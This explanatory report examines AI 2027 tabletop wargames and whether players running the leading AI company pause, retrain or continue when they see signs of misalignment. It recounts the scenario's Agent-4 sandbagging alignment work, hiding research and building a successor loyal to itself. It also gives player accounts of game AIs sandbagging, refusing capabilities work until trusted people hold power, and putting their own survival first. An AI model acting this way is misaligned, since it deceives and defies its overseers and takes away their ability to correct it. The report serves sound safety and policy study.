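# Do players running the leading AI company slow down when shown signs of misalignment? Evidence from AI 2027 tabletop exercises

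## The exercise and the choice it puts to the leading AI company

*AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month as it builds AI systems that surpass people at AI research. The story has two endings, which diverge when OpenBrain finds signs that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. In the "race" ending the company carries on, and in the "slowdown" ending it reins the system in and builds a safer one. The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI.

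The same group has turned the situation into a tabletop exercise, or wargame, and run it more than thirty times. In this facilitated role-play, participants play decision-makers and work through a scenario in rounds. One participant, the leading-company player, plays the head of the most advanced AI company and may face the question on which the written story branches, while other participants press for an answer. No published tally of those players' choices has been found. The evidence consists of organisers' remarks, players' recollections and inference from similar cases, and interpreting it requires some understanding of the pressures the player faces.

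### Misalignment, automated research and the value of a lead

The behaviour of a modern AI system comes from training, not line-by-line programming. Developers train a very large neural network first to predict text, then to follow instructions, then to complete long tasks, and the training strengthens whatever tendencies earn the best scores. A company can write down how the system ought to behave (OpenBrain calls its document the Spec) and train the system on that document, but it has no reliable way to look inside the network and check whether the system learned what was intended. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its developers intended.

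AI 2027 describes two degrees of misalignment. Agent-3 tells its makers what they want to hear, covers up evidence of failure and is dependably honest only where the training process can verify an answer, but it does not plot against the company as its successor, Agent-4, does. Most of Agent-4's training rewards success on difficult tasks and a small part rewards honesty, but outside a narrow, checkable domain the training cannot distinguish honest claims from those that only look honest. In the scenario, Agent-4 ends up treating the Spec roughly as a chief executive treats regulations he would like to see repealed. The AI Futures Project is tentative about this picture, and in a note it calls it quite plausible that a system like Agent-4 would care about human well-being to some extent.

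The danger grows because OpenBrain keeps its best systems in-house and uses them for AI research, including the design of their own successors. AI 2027 measures the effect with an "AI R&D progress multiplier", the factor by which AI help speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of work with AI achieves what would take a week and a half without it. About half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the other half from additional computing power, which grows at its usual rate. A multiplier of *m* therefore speeds up overall progress by roughly (*m* + 1)/2, or about 5.5 when the multiplier is 10. In the scenario the multiplier climbs from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. Agent-4 arrives that September, with 300,000 copies running at about fifty times the speed of human thought, and the company's human researchers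 can barely follow the work.

A company's lead is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival. OpenBrain's American competitors start out three to nine months behind. DeepCent, the fictional Chinese champion, is two months behind by the autumn of 2027, helped by the theft in February of the weights of Agent-2, an earlier OpenBrain model. (Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and whoever has them can run it.) At a multiplier between 25 and 50, two months of work equal roughly four to eight years of algorithmic progress at the old human pace. This conversion somewhat overstates the lead, since the easy gains within any one design run out, but it explains why the characters fight over weeks. American defence officials in the story wonder whether a six-month lead in cyberwarfare could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. If a cautious company takes a month to check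 a suspect system, that shortens its lead by a month.

The dilemma would be the same in a year other than 2027. When AI 2027 was published, 2027 was its authors' single most likely year, and their median forecasts were somewhat later.

### The evidence against Agent-4

By September 2027 Agent-3 is testing Agent-4, and two findings cause alarm. First, when Agent-3 adds random "noise" to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks (research on making AI systems trustworthy). Noise should make a competent system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing the work badly and that the noise disrupted this. Second, the company monitors the network's internal activity with probes, which are detectors trained on examples of bad behaviour. The probes repeatedly pick up signs that copies of Agent-4 are thinking about deception and AI takeover,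 sometimes during unrelated tasks.

The safety team also makes a more general argument based on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive in order to study them. OpenBrain's methods cannot reliably detect or remove the deception in these models. A scheming model could therefore survive the company's training and pass its tests, though it is not known whether Agent-4 is one.

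Sceptics inside the company have decent replies. Probes give false alarms, and so does red-teaming, the practice of provoking a system into misbehaving under test. Agent-4 works on alignment, so it has to think about takeover some of the time. Each anomaly on its own could be one more oddity in a field full of them. Their weakest reply is that even a hostile Agent-4 would be monitored by Agent-3 and confined to secure data centres, since Agent-4 is much cleverer than its monitor and by this point handles the company's cybersecurity.

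OpenBrain is lucky to have even this much evidence. AI 2027 describes it as very plausible that nobody would catch such a system. Agent-4 foresaw the noise test and deliberately underperformed on some unrelated tasks too, so that its alignment work would not stand out in a comparison, but it guessed wrong about which tasks the testers would use. A player running the leading company who gets warning signs this good is therefore better informed than the organisers expect a real chief executive to be.

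### Who decides, and what follows

The safety team asks the company to suspend Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it design a new system that people can understand, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is only circumstantial and a competitor is two months behind. Then a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Amid public fury, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which must decide whether to suspend Agent-4.

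The worried researchers argue to the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of AI takeover. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give away America's lead unless the government either sabotages the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiates a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive feigns neutrality and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets additional safety training and more sophisticated monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

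The two camps disagree about two probabilities that nobody in the room can measure. One is the chance that Agent-4 is hostile and the extra safeguards fail, and the other is the chance that falling behind ends comparably badly. If the two outcomes are equally bad and nothing else matters, slowing down is right whenever the first is more likely. If DeepCent's model has the same fault, losing the race means that someone else's misaligned AI arrives first, which is a reason to keep going. But the fault also gives DeepCent a reason to want a halt. In the race ending, Chinese safety researchers frighten their head of state into offering unprecedented concessions for a pause treaty, and the Americans, by then three months ahead, turn him down.

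In the race ending of the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4. OpenBrain modifies the Spec and retrains the system a little with a new technique. The warning signs go away, but the underlying fault remains. Agent-4 then behaves more cautiously and designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. Agent-5 is good enough at internal politics to keep the committee from ever seeing evidence that would make it slow down. Each superficial fix therefore leaves the committee with less evidence for its next decision.

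In the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and its first steps are surprisingly mild. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory that its half a million copies had used to communicate, so they must write to each other in English in a workplace chat that weaker models can read. OpenBrain uses the lies it finds there to train a lie detector. It had lie detectors before but ignored them because they raised too many false alarms. The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, five times the expertise it had.

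The newcomers take frozen copies of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolate them so they can't agree on a story, and ask each the same questions about its past research. The copies contradict one another. The investigation reveals that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read the inner workings of neural networks and had hidden the results, planning to use them to align the next system to itself. OpenBrain switches Agent-4 off only after this discovery, and restarts Agent-3. AI 2027 notes that this was enough evidence for OpenBrain's leadership and would have been "far more than enough" for most people.

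OpenBrain then builds a new model, Safer-1, from the early training of Agent-2. It leaves out the machinery that let later models think in a private code, so people can read Safer-1's reasoning. The company uses Agent-4 to help train it, since unaided humans can no longer keep up with the research. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it cannot plot without the overseers noticing. It is also much weaker, with a multiplier of 20 against 70 for Agent-4. By December 2027 OpenBrain has lost its lead, and the two countries' systems are about equal. It regains the lead only because the President has used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to give it the trailing American companies' computing power. Its share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's. Without that computing power, the company would have lost its position by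 slowing down, and a player considering the same step has no guarantee that the President's player will provide it.

The two votes are not evidence of how people choose. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending from the same branch point to find a path on which humans stay in control, which they found harder. They think voting to slow down is the better choice, but they don't endorse either ending as a plan.

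### How the exercise runs

The game opens before any of this, in April 2027 of the story. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, an American company has just built a "superhuman coder", an AI that does everything the best engineer at a top AI company can do, faster and more cheaply. China has stolen its weights and is running its own version. The organisers start there because it is the last stage of their scenario that feels to them anything like a robust prediction, and because they expect major governments to consider extreme moves soon afterwards. The leading-company player therefore starts after several large decisions have been made, with the race under way and AI already doing much of the company's research.

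A session takes four hours and suits eight to fourteen people. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the AI Futures Project's appeal for developers to build a digital version, lists the US President, China and the chief executive of the frontier company as example roles. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a game with a dozen players, whose roles also included a White House chief of staff, the entire AI safety community (played by one man) and the AI (played by Adler).

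Each round in that game took 30 minutes and represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable, above all at training more powerful AI. A four-hour game has room for at most eight such rounds, and fewer once the facilitator has briefed the players. In the scenario, Agent-4 appears five months after the starting date, so a game that followed the same timeline would reach the first serious warning signs in its second or third round. Most games run until someone has built superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

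The player controlling the AI systems begins by rolling dice to determine the AI's values. The roll may produce an AI that shares human values, one with other priorities, or a mixed case, such as an AI that has no malice but will put its own survival first if it has to choose. Rolling dice means the organisers don't have to decide the hardest question, whether the AI is aligned, and it gives the leading-company player a real chance of facing a trustworthy AI. The result has to stay hidden from the other players, because a chief executive who knew it would have no dilemma about whether to slow down.

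Little else has been published about how the exercise works. A reader who responded to the organisers' appeal asked whether a write-up existed, and remarked that the public summary contained very little about the mechanics. The *About Us* page gives no rules for private conversations. Wargames commonly allow these, and they could matter a good deal here, since an AI player could plead its case to the chief executive in private, and a chief executive could privately ask the President for protection from competitors before agreeing to stop.

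There is also no published procedure for deciding what follows from a move, so the facilitator rules on it. A participant in one of the project's wargames, commenting on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, said the session lasted more than six hours and regretted that its realism depended on the game master having time to make quick, ad hoc judgements. If the leading company slows down for three months of safety research, the facilitator has to decide whether the research found the fault, whether retraining fixed it or hid it, and how far the Chinese player got in the meantime. In Adler's game the facilitator came from the AI 2027 team, which has stated in print that slowing down is the better choice. A player who knows this may expect more favourable rulings for being cautious.

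The leading-company player, like everyone else, starts out knowing that the company has a superhuman coder, that its weights have been stolen and that the Chinese project is close behind. The AI's goals stay hidden, as do any secret moves by the AI or by China until the facilitator reveals their effects. Warning signs are any evidence of misalignment that reaches the players, such as a failed test, a caught deception or a protest from the safety player. No public description specifies how strong these signs are or how a player gets them, and both may well vary between games. Whatever the rules, players also know that they are in an *AI 2027* exercise, where the AI may be treacherous, and many will have read the scenario. They should therefore be quicker to suspect the AI than a real chief executive who has spent years hearing that the company's methods work well enough.

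### The possible responses

When a warning sign appears, the player can *continue* at the same pace and keep using the suspect system. The player can also *continue with added safeguards*, which means using the system under closer monitoring, with narrower permissions or with a lock on the shared memory, for example. This second option is close to the compromise that OpenBrain's chief executive offers.

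To *retrain* is to change the system itself, which can be done in two very different ways. The quick way is to train the suspect system further, but the warning signs tend to disappear whether this removes the bad goals or teaches the system to conceal them. OpenBrain faces this problem as early as Agent-3, which lies less often as it goes through honesty training, though nobody can tell which of the two has happened. The other way is to return to an earlier system that people still trust and rebuild from there. This is slow and expensive, but it is the approach that works in the slowdown ending.

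To *pause* is to stop the training or internal use of the suspect system, or of all more capable systems, for some time. A pause doesn't fix the system, but it gives the company time to find out what is wrong. It also works only if the system doesn't prevent it. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, explores a version of Agent-4 that might resist being shut down.

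The remaining possibility is *a halt imposed by someone else*. In *AI 2027*, the government and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres, diplomats sketch a treaty under which both countries would stop, and the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres. In the game, other players control these measures. A participant may well remember such a halt simply as "we paused", but it is not evidence that the leading-company player chose caution.

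Players' moves mix these categories, and so do both written endings. In the race ending, the company continues, retrains the system lightly and adds safeguards. In the slowdown ending, it starts with safeguards and only later stops the system and rebuilds, so on the day of the vote the two courses look more alike than their names suggest. A useful way to classify a reported game is by whether the suspect system kept doing research while the company looked for the fault. If it did, the player continued, whatever they announced to the table.

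### One invented round

Suppose it is October 2027, the leading company is two months ahead, and the round covers three months. The facilitator describes the state of the race. The safety player reports that noise has improved the AI's work on alignment. The AI player, whose dice roll made the AI's own survival its top priority, calls the result a quirk of the test and offers to help fix it. The player acting as President asks whether the United States is still ahead.

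The effect of each answer on the lead depends on the leader's pace relative to the Chinese company's, which is counted as 1. With the suspect system, the leader moves at 1.33, which extends its lead from two months to three by the end of the round, about the same gain as OpenBrain makes in the race ending. With only an older system, it moves at 0.4. The ratio between these two paces roughly matches the ratio between Agent-4's multiplier and Safer-1's. Extra monitoring slows the leader to 1.2. The final lead is the starting lead plus, for each stretch of the round, the difference between the leader's pace and the rival's, multiplied by the length of the stretch in months. If the company retrains the suspect system for a month while using the older one, then resumes full speed for the remaining two months, its final lead is 2 + (0.4 − 1) × 1 + (1.33 − 1) × 2, or about 2.1 months.

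| The player's move | Leader's pace | Lead after the round |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1.33 throughout | 3.0 months |
| Continue with added safeguards | 1.2 throughout | 2.6 months |
| Retrain the suspect system | 0.4 for one month, then 1.33 | 2.1 months |
| Return to the older system and rebuild | 0.4 throughout | 0.2 months |
| Pause all advanced work for one month | 0 for one month, then 1.33 | 1.7 months |
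| Pause all advanced work for the round | 0 throughout | 1 month behind |
| Halt imposed on both companies | 0 for both | 2.0 months |

The paces are made up, and a facilitator would state the result rather than calculate it. The ranking of the responses by how much of the lead they preserve is less arbitrary. The player cannot verify that the responses preserving most of the lead have worked, because a system that has only stopped showing signs of misalignment gives the same test results as one that has been fixed. Rebuilding from an older system produces something the company can inspect, but it uses up nearly the whole lead. A halt that binds both sides keeps the lead at two months, but the Chinese player has to agree to it or be forced into it.

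The length of a round also affects the choice. One turn represents three months, which is longer than the company's entire lead, so a player who thinks in whole turns will see a pause as giving up the lead, four months worse than carrying on. By the same comparison, a one-month pause leaves the company only 1.3 months worse off. A facilitator who lets the company stop for a few weeks in the middle of a round therefore makes caution far less damaging than one who treats "we pause" as the move for the whole turn. The organisers' public description does not say which of these the rules allow.

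## What the organisers report across their games

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the AI Futures Project said the scenario had drawn on about 25 games, and the total has since passed 30. There is no tally of how often the leading-company player paused, retrained or continued, only a few general remarks from the organisers, most of them by Kokotajlo. No comparable remarks were found from Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean, Jonas Vollmer or Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's text for general readers.

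The games also differed in their starting situations and in how they settled whether the AIs were misaligned, so a tally of all thirty-odd games would mix different versions. The early games were research for a story that was still being written, and one complete draft was scrapped, so some players probably began from a situation unlike the published one. Kokotajlo has described telling the AI player that it was "up to you to decide" whether the AIs were misaligned, whereas Adler rolled dice. A player who is free to choose may well make the AIs misaligned more often than dice rolls would, and the company would then face more warning signs.

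### What usually happens, as the organisers remember it

Kokotajlo made his broadest remark about the games in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recorded on 9 September 2025. He said that "probably in a majority of war games" there is fairly strong demand for some sort of deal. The leaders of the United States, China and other countries worry about misalignment, unemployment and other dangers of AI. They also fear that if they hold back, the other side will automate its AI research, build weapons and robots, and perhaps even undo nuclear deterrence. They would like to agree on what to do and how fast to go. Distrust stops them, because either side could sign and then run self-improving AI in a secret data centre.

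The remark is about heads of government, so we can't infer from it what the company does without a signed deal. In the invented round above, the company keeps its lead if a three-month halt binds both sides, but loses it by halting alone. Its chief executive could sincerely ask for a treaty and still carry on at full speed without one. So even if there is strong demand for a deal in most games, the company may voluntarily pause in almost none of them.

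Kokotajlo's remedy is verification, mainly by tracking AI chips. Inspectors would need to find only enough chips that a hidden site could not matter much. If a secret Chinese site ran at a tenth of the pace of the whole Chinese project, it would gain about nine days on a halted leader over the same three months. He thinks it is relatively easy to learn where chips are and whether they are switched on, but harder to tell whether they are training a new model or running an existing one. Without better devices, he said, countries would have to enforce a halt by shutting down each other's data centres and sending inspectors to check that the chips are cold. A facilitator who lets players have good verification should see more halts, but these would be agreements between governments, not evidence that the company was cautious.

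The fear of losing to China also comes up in Kokotajlo's second interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, from July 2026. One policy he sets out for a future president is to "burn the lead", which means staying in the race but adding guardrails. The guardrails have to be modest, because a delay of more than a few months would let China win. He was describing an option for a government, not reporting on games, but the leading-company player faces the same limit.

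In the same interview he argues that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the American companies slows China too. This weakens the reason for continuing. If the rival's pace in the invented round fell from 1 to 0.5 once the leader stopped producing anything to copy, the leader would end a three-month pause half a month ahead instead of one month behind. The argument is harder to apply to the exercise, though, because China already has the stolen weights of the superhuman coder and can use them for its own research. The players' beliefs about how much the rival depends on the leader may matter as much as their beliefs about the AI.

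There is one loose statement about how the games end. The Win-Win Podcast's *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), an episode with Kokotajlo released on 3 April, is described as explaining why "so many of them end with one person taking over the world". The wording is the show's, and Kokotajlo may have put it more carefully. Such an ending needs an AI that obeys that person at least long enough for the takeover, so in these games the AI was presumably loyal or somebody had made it so. A chief executive may have carried on with a system that happened to be trustworthy, or may have stopped, repaired an untrustworthy one and then resumed the race. Even a count of these endings would therefore not show how often players paused.

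A reader of *AI 2027* objected that Agent-4 would have realised that the company was on to it and acted to protect itself, and suggested several things it might have done. One of the scenario's authors called this the best objection so far and replied that none of those things had happened in the team's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. This is the closest the organisers have come to giving a count of what happens in play, but it covers only the moves the reader suggested, and the author did not say in how many games a company had tried to halt a hostile AI. Lack of imagination is a believable explanation, since Adler, who played the AI, admits that his plans were probably all worse than what a real superintelligence would think of. If AI players rarely fight back, a pause is safer and more likely to work in the game than in reality, and leading-company players who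 notice this would probably choose it more often.

Some 25 games fed into the AI 2027 scenario, and its race ending was written first. In the 2025 interview, Kokotajlo described the slowdown ending as the smallest change to the story that would plausibly lead to an acceptable outcome. If players running the leading company had nearly always stopped at the first warning sign, the first draft would probably have been different. This is only weak evidence of what players usually chose, because trend extrapolation, expert feedback and Kokotajlo's own time at OpenAI also shaped the story, and some of the games may have come after the draft.

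### What a tally could show

Suppose that the organisers went back through 25 games and found that the leading-company player had paused in 5. The observed rate would be 20 per cent, but 25 games are few, and a different 25 would have given a different figure. A confidence interval expresses how far chance alone could have moved the result. The Wilson interval, which behaves well for small samples, contains every true rate *p* that lies close enough to the observed share. If *x* is the number of pauses and *n* the number of games, "close enough" at the 95 per cent level means

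|*x*/*n* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 5 pauses in 25 games, this gives a range of about 9 to 39 per cent. Such a tally would show that most players do not pause, but not whether one in ten or one in three does.

Even 25 games without a pause would be compatible with a true pause rate of about one game in eight. With *x* = 0, the formula gives an upper limit of 1.96²/(*n* + 1.96²), or about 13 per cent. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the number of games and gives 12 per cent. At roughly that rate, 25 games in a row without a pause would happen one time in twenty.

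| Invented tally | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pauses in 25 games | 0% | 0–13% |
| 5 pauses in 25 games | 20% | 9–39% |
| 13 pauses in 25 games | 52% | 33–70% |
| 5 pauses in the 12 games with a warning sign | 42% | 19–68% |
| 5 pauses in 25 games, adjusted for shared facilitators | 20% | 6–49% |

Kokotajlo claimed only that deals happened in a majority of games, and the row for 13 games corresponds to a bare majority. Even an exact count of 13 would be compatible with a true rate of one in three. Kokotajlo was estimating from memory, and he qualified his estimate with "probably". The interval doesn't account for errors of memory, and a game that ended in a robot war is easier to recall than one in which the chief executive delayed a training run for a month.

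The rate also depends heavily on which games are counted. In some games the leading-company player never sees a warning sign, either because the AI is trustworthy or because a hostile AI gives nothing away. Those games provide no information about how people respond to warning signs. If only 12 of the 25 games produced a sign and all 5 pauses came from those 12, the rate would roughly double, from 20 to 42 per cent, and the interval would become too wide to exclude much.

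The formula also assumes that the games are independent, but they aren't, because a small team supplies the facilitators and each of them has habits, such as how alarming they make the evidence or how fast they let China catch up. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of games by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of games per facilitator and *r* measures how alike one facilitator's games are, from 0 (no more alike than any two games) to 1 (always the same outcome). If five facilitators ran five games each and *r* were 0.3, which is a guess, the divisor would be 2.2, and the 25 games would carry about as much information as 11 independent ones. The interval for a 20 per cent rate would then run from 6 to 49 per cent.

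Repeat players cause the same problem, and their behaviour also changes. Someone who has seen a misaligned AI take over in one game is unlikely to treat safety memos the same way in the next, so the rate may drift as the pool of players becomes more experienced. The players are also not a random sample. People who spend an afternoon acting out the arrival of superintelligence already take the idea seriously, and these calculations don't correct for that.

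Comparisons between types of game would need far more sessions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a rule change raises the pause rate from 20 to 40 per cent, at the usual significance level, the organisers would need about 80 games of each type, more than five times as many as they have reported altogether. Even without that many games, the facilitator could record at the end of each one the AI's true goals, the size of the lead, the warning signs that reached the company, whether the suspect system was still doing research a month later and who had ordered any halt. Thirty such records would not settle the pause rate, but they would give others something to check, which the current estimate of "probably in a majority" does not.

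### Role-play as evidence

Even a perfect tally would count choices made by people playing a role. The organisers have not published a point-by-point answer to this objection. Their general defence, on the scenario's site, is that painting a whole picture of the future makes people notice questions and connections they had missed, or realise that a possibility is more or less likely than they had thought. They compare this to the US military's war games about a conflict over Taiwan. The defence is sound for noticing things, since one game in which everybody wants a treaty but nobody dares to sign it is enough to show why verification matters. It is weaker for judging how likely something is, because that requires players to choose roughly as real executives would, and several features of the exercise push them to choose differently.

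Players are told to act as their characters would, which probably makes them pause less often than they would in their own names, since many of them are more worried about AI than the person they are playing. Kokotajlo hands out roles in the form "you are the CEO of OpenBrain", and Adler describes players pursuing their characters' goals with the help of their own experience in fields such as AI and national security. Their choices therefore reflect what they believe about chief executives, which may be a caricature. Kokotajlo said in 2025 that most people at the AI companies don't think alignment is difficult and expect to fix problems as they go, while a significant minority want a lead so that they can use some of it for safety work. A player who faithfully portrays the majority will continue, and one who portrays the minority will pause for a few months. Whether the instruction brings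 the rate of pausing closer to reality depends on whether players have read the person correctly. The organisers invite researchers from the leading companies, which helps, although watching a chief executive at work is different from answering to the investors.

Familiarity with the story has the opposite effect, because players who have read *AI 2027* are primed to distrust the AI and to pause. The dice partly correct for this, since a player who assumes treachery will sometimes give up the lead for nothing. The problem is also smaller for the exercises that went into the scenario. Nobody playing before April 2025 could have read the published version, though some may have seen drafts, since more than a hundred people gave feedback on the text. If the organisers publish results, comparing games from before and after that date would be an easy way to see how much the story influences its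 readers. The story might also make some players less willing to pause. Kokotajlo calls the slowdown ending an "incredibly terrifying path" on which humanity gets quite lucky, and a player who agrees may not think a pause by one company is worthwhile.

Players have no real stakes in the outcome, which could bias the games in either direction. A leading-company player who pauses loses no revenue, employees or standing with a board, and the rival who overtakes them is just another player. Kokotajlo points out that real companies have an incentive to cover up concerning signs, since evidence of misalignment reflects badly on them, and players have no equivalent incentive. On the other hand, players also lose nothing if humanity goes extinct in the game. Curiosity encourages them to carry on, as does the format, because a long pause makes the game dull. The missing commercial pressure is probably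 the larger effect, because a real executive feels that pressure every day, whereas the catastrophe is hypothetical for executives and players alike. If so, the games overstate how readily companies would stop. This is a judgement, and someone who has watched players readily risk catastrophe in the game might reach the opposite one.

The facilitator's influence is the hardest to assess, because two views that Kokotajlo holds would affect play in opposite directions. In the July 2026 interview he said that AIs are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. A facilitator who agrees will tend to let reckless companies' games end in disaster, which teaches returning players to pause. But Kokotajlo also ridiculed the idea that three months would be enough to solve alignment, since dangerous faults can stay hidden until it is too late and developers may have to halt, reassess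 and even restart training several times on the way to superintelligence. A facilitator who applies that view will rule that a company came back from a three-month pause with its problem unsolved and its lead gone, which teaches players that pausing isn't worthwhile. A facilitator could make either ruling honestly, so without written rules for what a month of safety research achieves, the rate of pausing in these games partly reflects which lesson the players have already learned.

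## Players' own accounts of single games

Published accounts cover five games that began from something like the standard *AI 2027* position. Only one of the people giving these accounts, Zvi Mowshowitz, played the company. He writes a weekly newsletter on AI and played in November 2024, five months before the scenario came out. The other accounts come from Steven Adler, who played the AI, and from a few people in an online discussion, some of whom had played and one of whom was apparently repeating someone else's story.

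### The company's chair at The Curve

Two groups played Kokotajlo's exercise at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, California, meant to bring together people who worry about AI and people who don't. The exercise then set the takeoff, when AI improves quickly by doing its own research, in 2026, and the players used the names of real companies and politicians. Mowshowitz, in the outdoor group, played OpenAI and tried to do what he thought its chief executive, Sam Altman, would do.

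The company's alignment team was worried, though Mowshowitz doesn't say what it had found. He took its statements seriously and gave it basically whatever it insisted on, which he considered generous to Altman. He paid no more attention to alignment than that because he didn't think his character would have. At one point his side tried to take its concerns to the President, but the woman playing Trump was busy with geopolitics and did not respond. Later the American AI projects merged, and a die roll settled the struggle over who would run the combined project. Altman lost, and Mowshowitz ended up playing Elon Musk.

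This response is closest to the option of continuing with added safeguards. Mowshowitz doesn't use those words, but he agrees with Jan Kulveit, the AI safety researcher who played the AIs at his table, that the human players all end up handing their work over to the AIs. A company that does this is still using the suspect system for its research.

Mowshowitz also writes that "we had a pause at the end," but doesn't say who ordered it or which companies it bound. He thought it was too loose to work by that stage, and that the AIs would presumably have prevented one strict enough to work. Counting this game as one in which the company paused would be misleading, because the pause came late, may have been someone else's decision and probably changed nothing.

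The game ended well because a dice roll had given the AIs "true morality", which Mowshowitz compares to coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. He believes misaligned AIs are far more likely in such a scenario, and that the same play would have ended badly with them. The alignment team's worries were reasonable, but the AIs turned out to be trustworthy, so a leading-company player who stopped at the first worry would have lost time without any benefit. Mowshowitz could not have known the AIs were trustworthy when he made his choices.

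### Why handing over to the AIs is so attractive

Mowshowitz's main reason for handing control to the AIs is that the others will do it anyway, and then you lose. The AIs only had to appear helpful and aligned, without manipulating anyone. He came away thinking that the pull to trust them, and to accept ruin if they turn out to be misaligned, is even stronger than he had realised. The one exception he allows is a collective agreement not to hand over control.

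The argument is stronger than it first looks, as a little algebra shows. Let *q* be the chance that the company's own AI is hostile and *r* the chance that the rival's is. Count a win for the company as 1, a win for the rival as *v* (somewhere between 0 and 1) and a takeover by a hostile AI as 0. Handing over is then worth 1 − *q*, and holding back alone is worth *v*(1 − *r*), because the rival hands over to its own AI instead. Holding back alone is the better choice only if

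*v*(1 − *r*) > 1 − *q*.

Suppose a company values a rival's win half as much as its own, and the chances that its own AI and the rival's AI are hostile, *q* and *r*, are both 50 per cent. Handing over is then worth 0.5 and holding back 0.25. If a warning sign raises both chances to 90 per cent, handing over is worth 0.1 and holding back 0.05, so the company should still hand over, although it now expects disaster. A warning sign that leaves *q* and *r* equal cannot change the answer, but one that concerns only the company's own system can. If *q* rises to 90 per cent and *r* stays at 50, holding back is worth 0.25 and handing over 0.1.

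A leading-company player therefore has to ask whether a failed test reflects a problem with this particular model or with how everyone trains models. In *AI 2027* it is mostly the latter, which makes the failure more frightening but a weaker reason to stop alone. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a company that stops publicly and shows its evidence may persuade the rival or the government to stop too. In Mowshowitz's game, the attempt to reach the President failed only because she was busy.

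Mowshowitz drew another lesson about when a player should stop. If most worlds turn out well unless someone actively spoils them, players should mainly avoid wrecking a good position, but if most worlds are heading for a loss, they have to turn the game around or recognise that they can't and halt it. A reader added that players who can no longer win might still steer towards a less terrible defeat, for instance by avoiding AIs that are spiteful or prone to fight one another. On both views, the decision to stop depends on how a player judges the odds before any particular sign of misalignment appears. Mowshowitz himself thought misaligned AIs were likely, but he acted on the estimate of the man he was playing, whom he took to be less worried.

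How the technology developed also mattered a great deal, especially when AIs became superhumanly persuasive. If that happens early, the company's head may already be taking advice from a system that can talk him out of stopping, before tests have shown anything worrying. The same reader liked rolling dice for contested assumptions like this, so that no single group of players' guess would decide the outcome.

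### An AI that puts its own survival first

Adler described his game in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in June 2025. His dice roll produced the mixed case, an AI without malice that puts its own survival first. The introductory post stops there and refers readers to the newsletter for the lessons, so it doesn't describe any warning sign, the company's response or the ending. Adler also doesn't identify who played the company in that post. When he describes what separates the two endings of *AI 2027*, he mentions the choices of influential groups such as the American and Chinese governments.

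We can still learn something from the roll about the situation the leading-company player at that table faced. An AI of this kind behaves well until somebody forces the choice on it. Tests that never threaten it find nothing, since it has nothing to hide, and a company could collect months of clean results. Trying to switch it off or train different values into it would reveal the problem, and a worried company would do that next. With such an AI, the added safeguards that Mowshowitz granted his alignment team would probably have caused no incident, and the danger would have come with a pause or retraining.

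The AI would also have had a motive to give bad advice. An AI that wants to survive has reason to recommend closer monitoring when asked whether the company should stop using it while engineers look for a fault. That advice would sound sensible, because closer monitoring often is. Even a human player in Adler's role can work this out.

### Games in which the AI held back

The remaining games were described in a discussion of whether AIs might refuse to do capabilities research, meaning research aimed at making AI systems more powerful. None of the people describing them says when they took place, and only one says outright that the game was an *AI 2027* exercise, so the starting positions may have varied.

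One commenter, who spoke of "our" exercises and so probably helped run them, recalled a game in which every AI was misaligned. The AIs basically refused to improve themselves rapidly to superintelligence because they didn't think they could control what they would build. OpenBrain faces the same problem with Agent-4, but the AIs were more cautious than OpenBrain. The commenter doesn't say what the human players did or whether they understood why progress had slowed.

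In another game, the AI on the Western side was aligned, but the other players did not know it. Whenever the Western powers tried to get it to show everything it could do, the AI player announced that it was sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. This horrified the other Western players, who assumed it was misaligned. After the game, the AI player explained that it had been ensuring a smooth transition to the world after human-level AI. The person who told this story had "heard a few" of them, so details may have been lost or added in retelling.

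A participant in an *AI 2027* game described a third case. The Trump administration had taken over the leading company, and the American AI refused to do any more capabilities work until people it trusted were in power there. The race with China continued, and the AI was willing to sabotage the Chinese project in the meantime. A second commenter, apparently from the same table, said that the AI was faithful to its written specification, which included a flourishing human future, but did not trust the leadership to be faithful to it. That player thought the game was unrealistic because the AI's starting values were optimistic, combining fidelity to the specification with a short-sighted habit of gaming whatever scored its work. Neither commenter says whether the company gave in.

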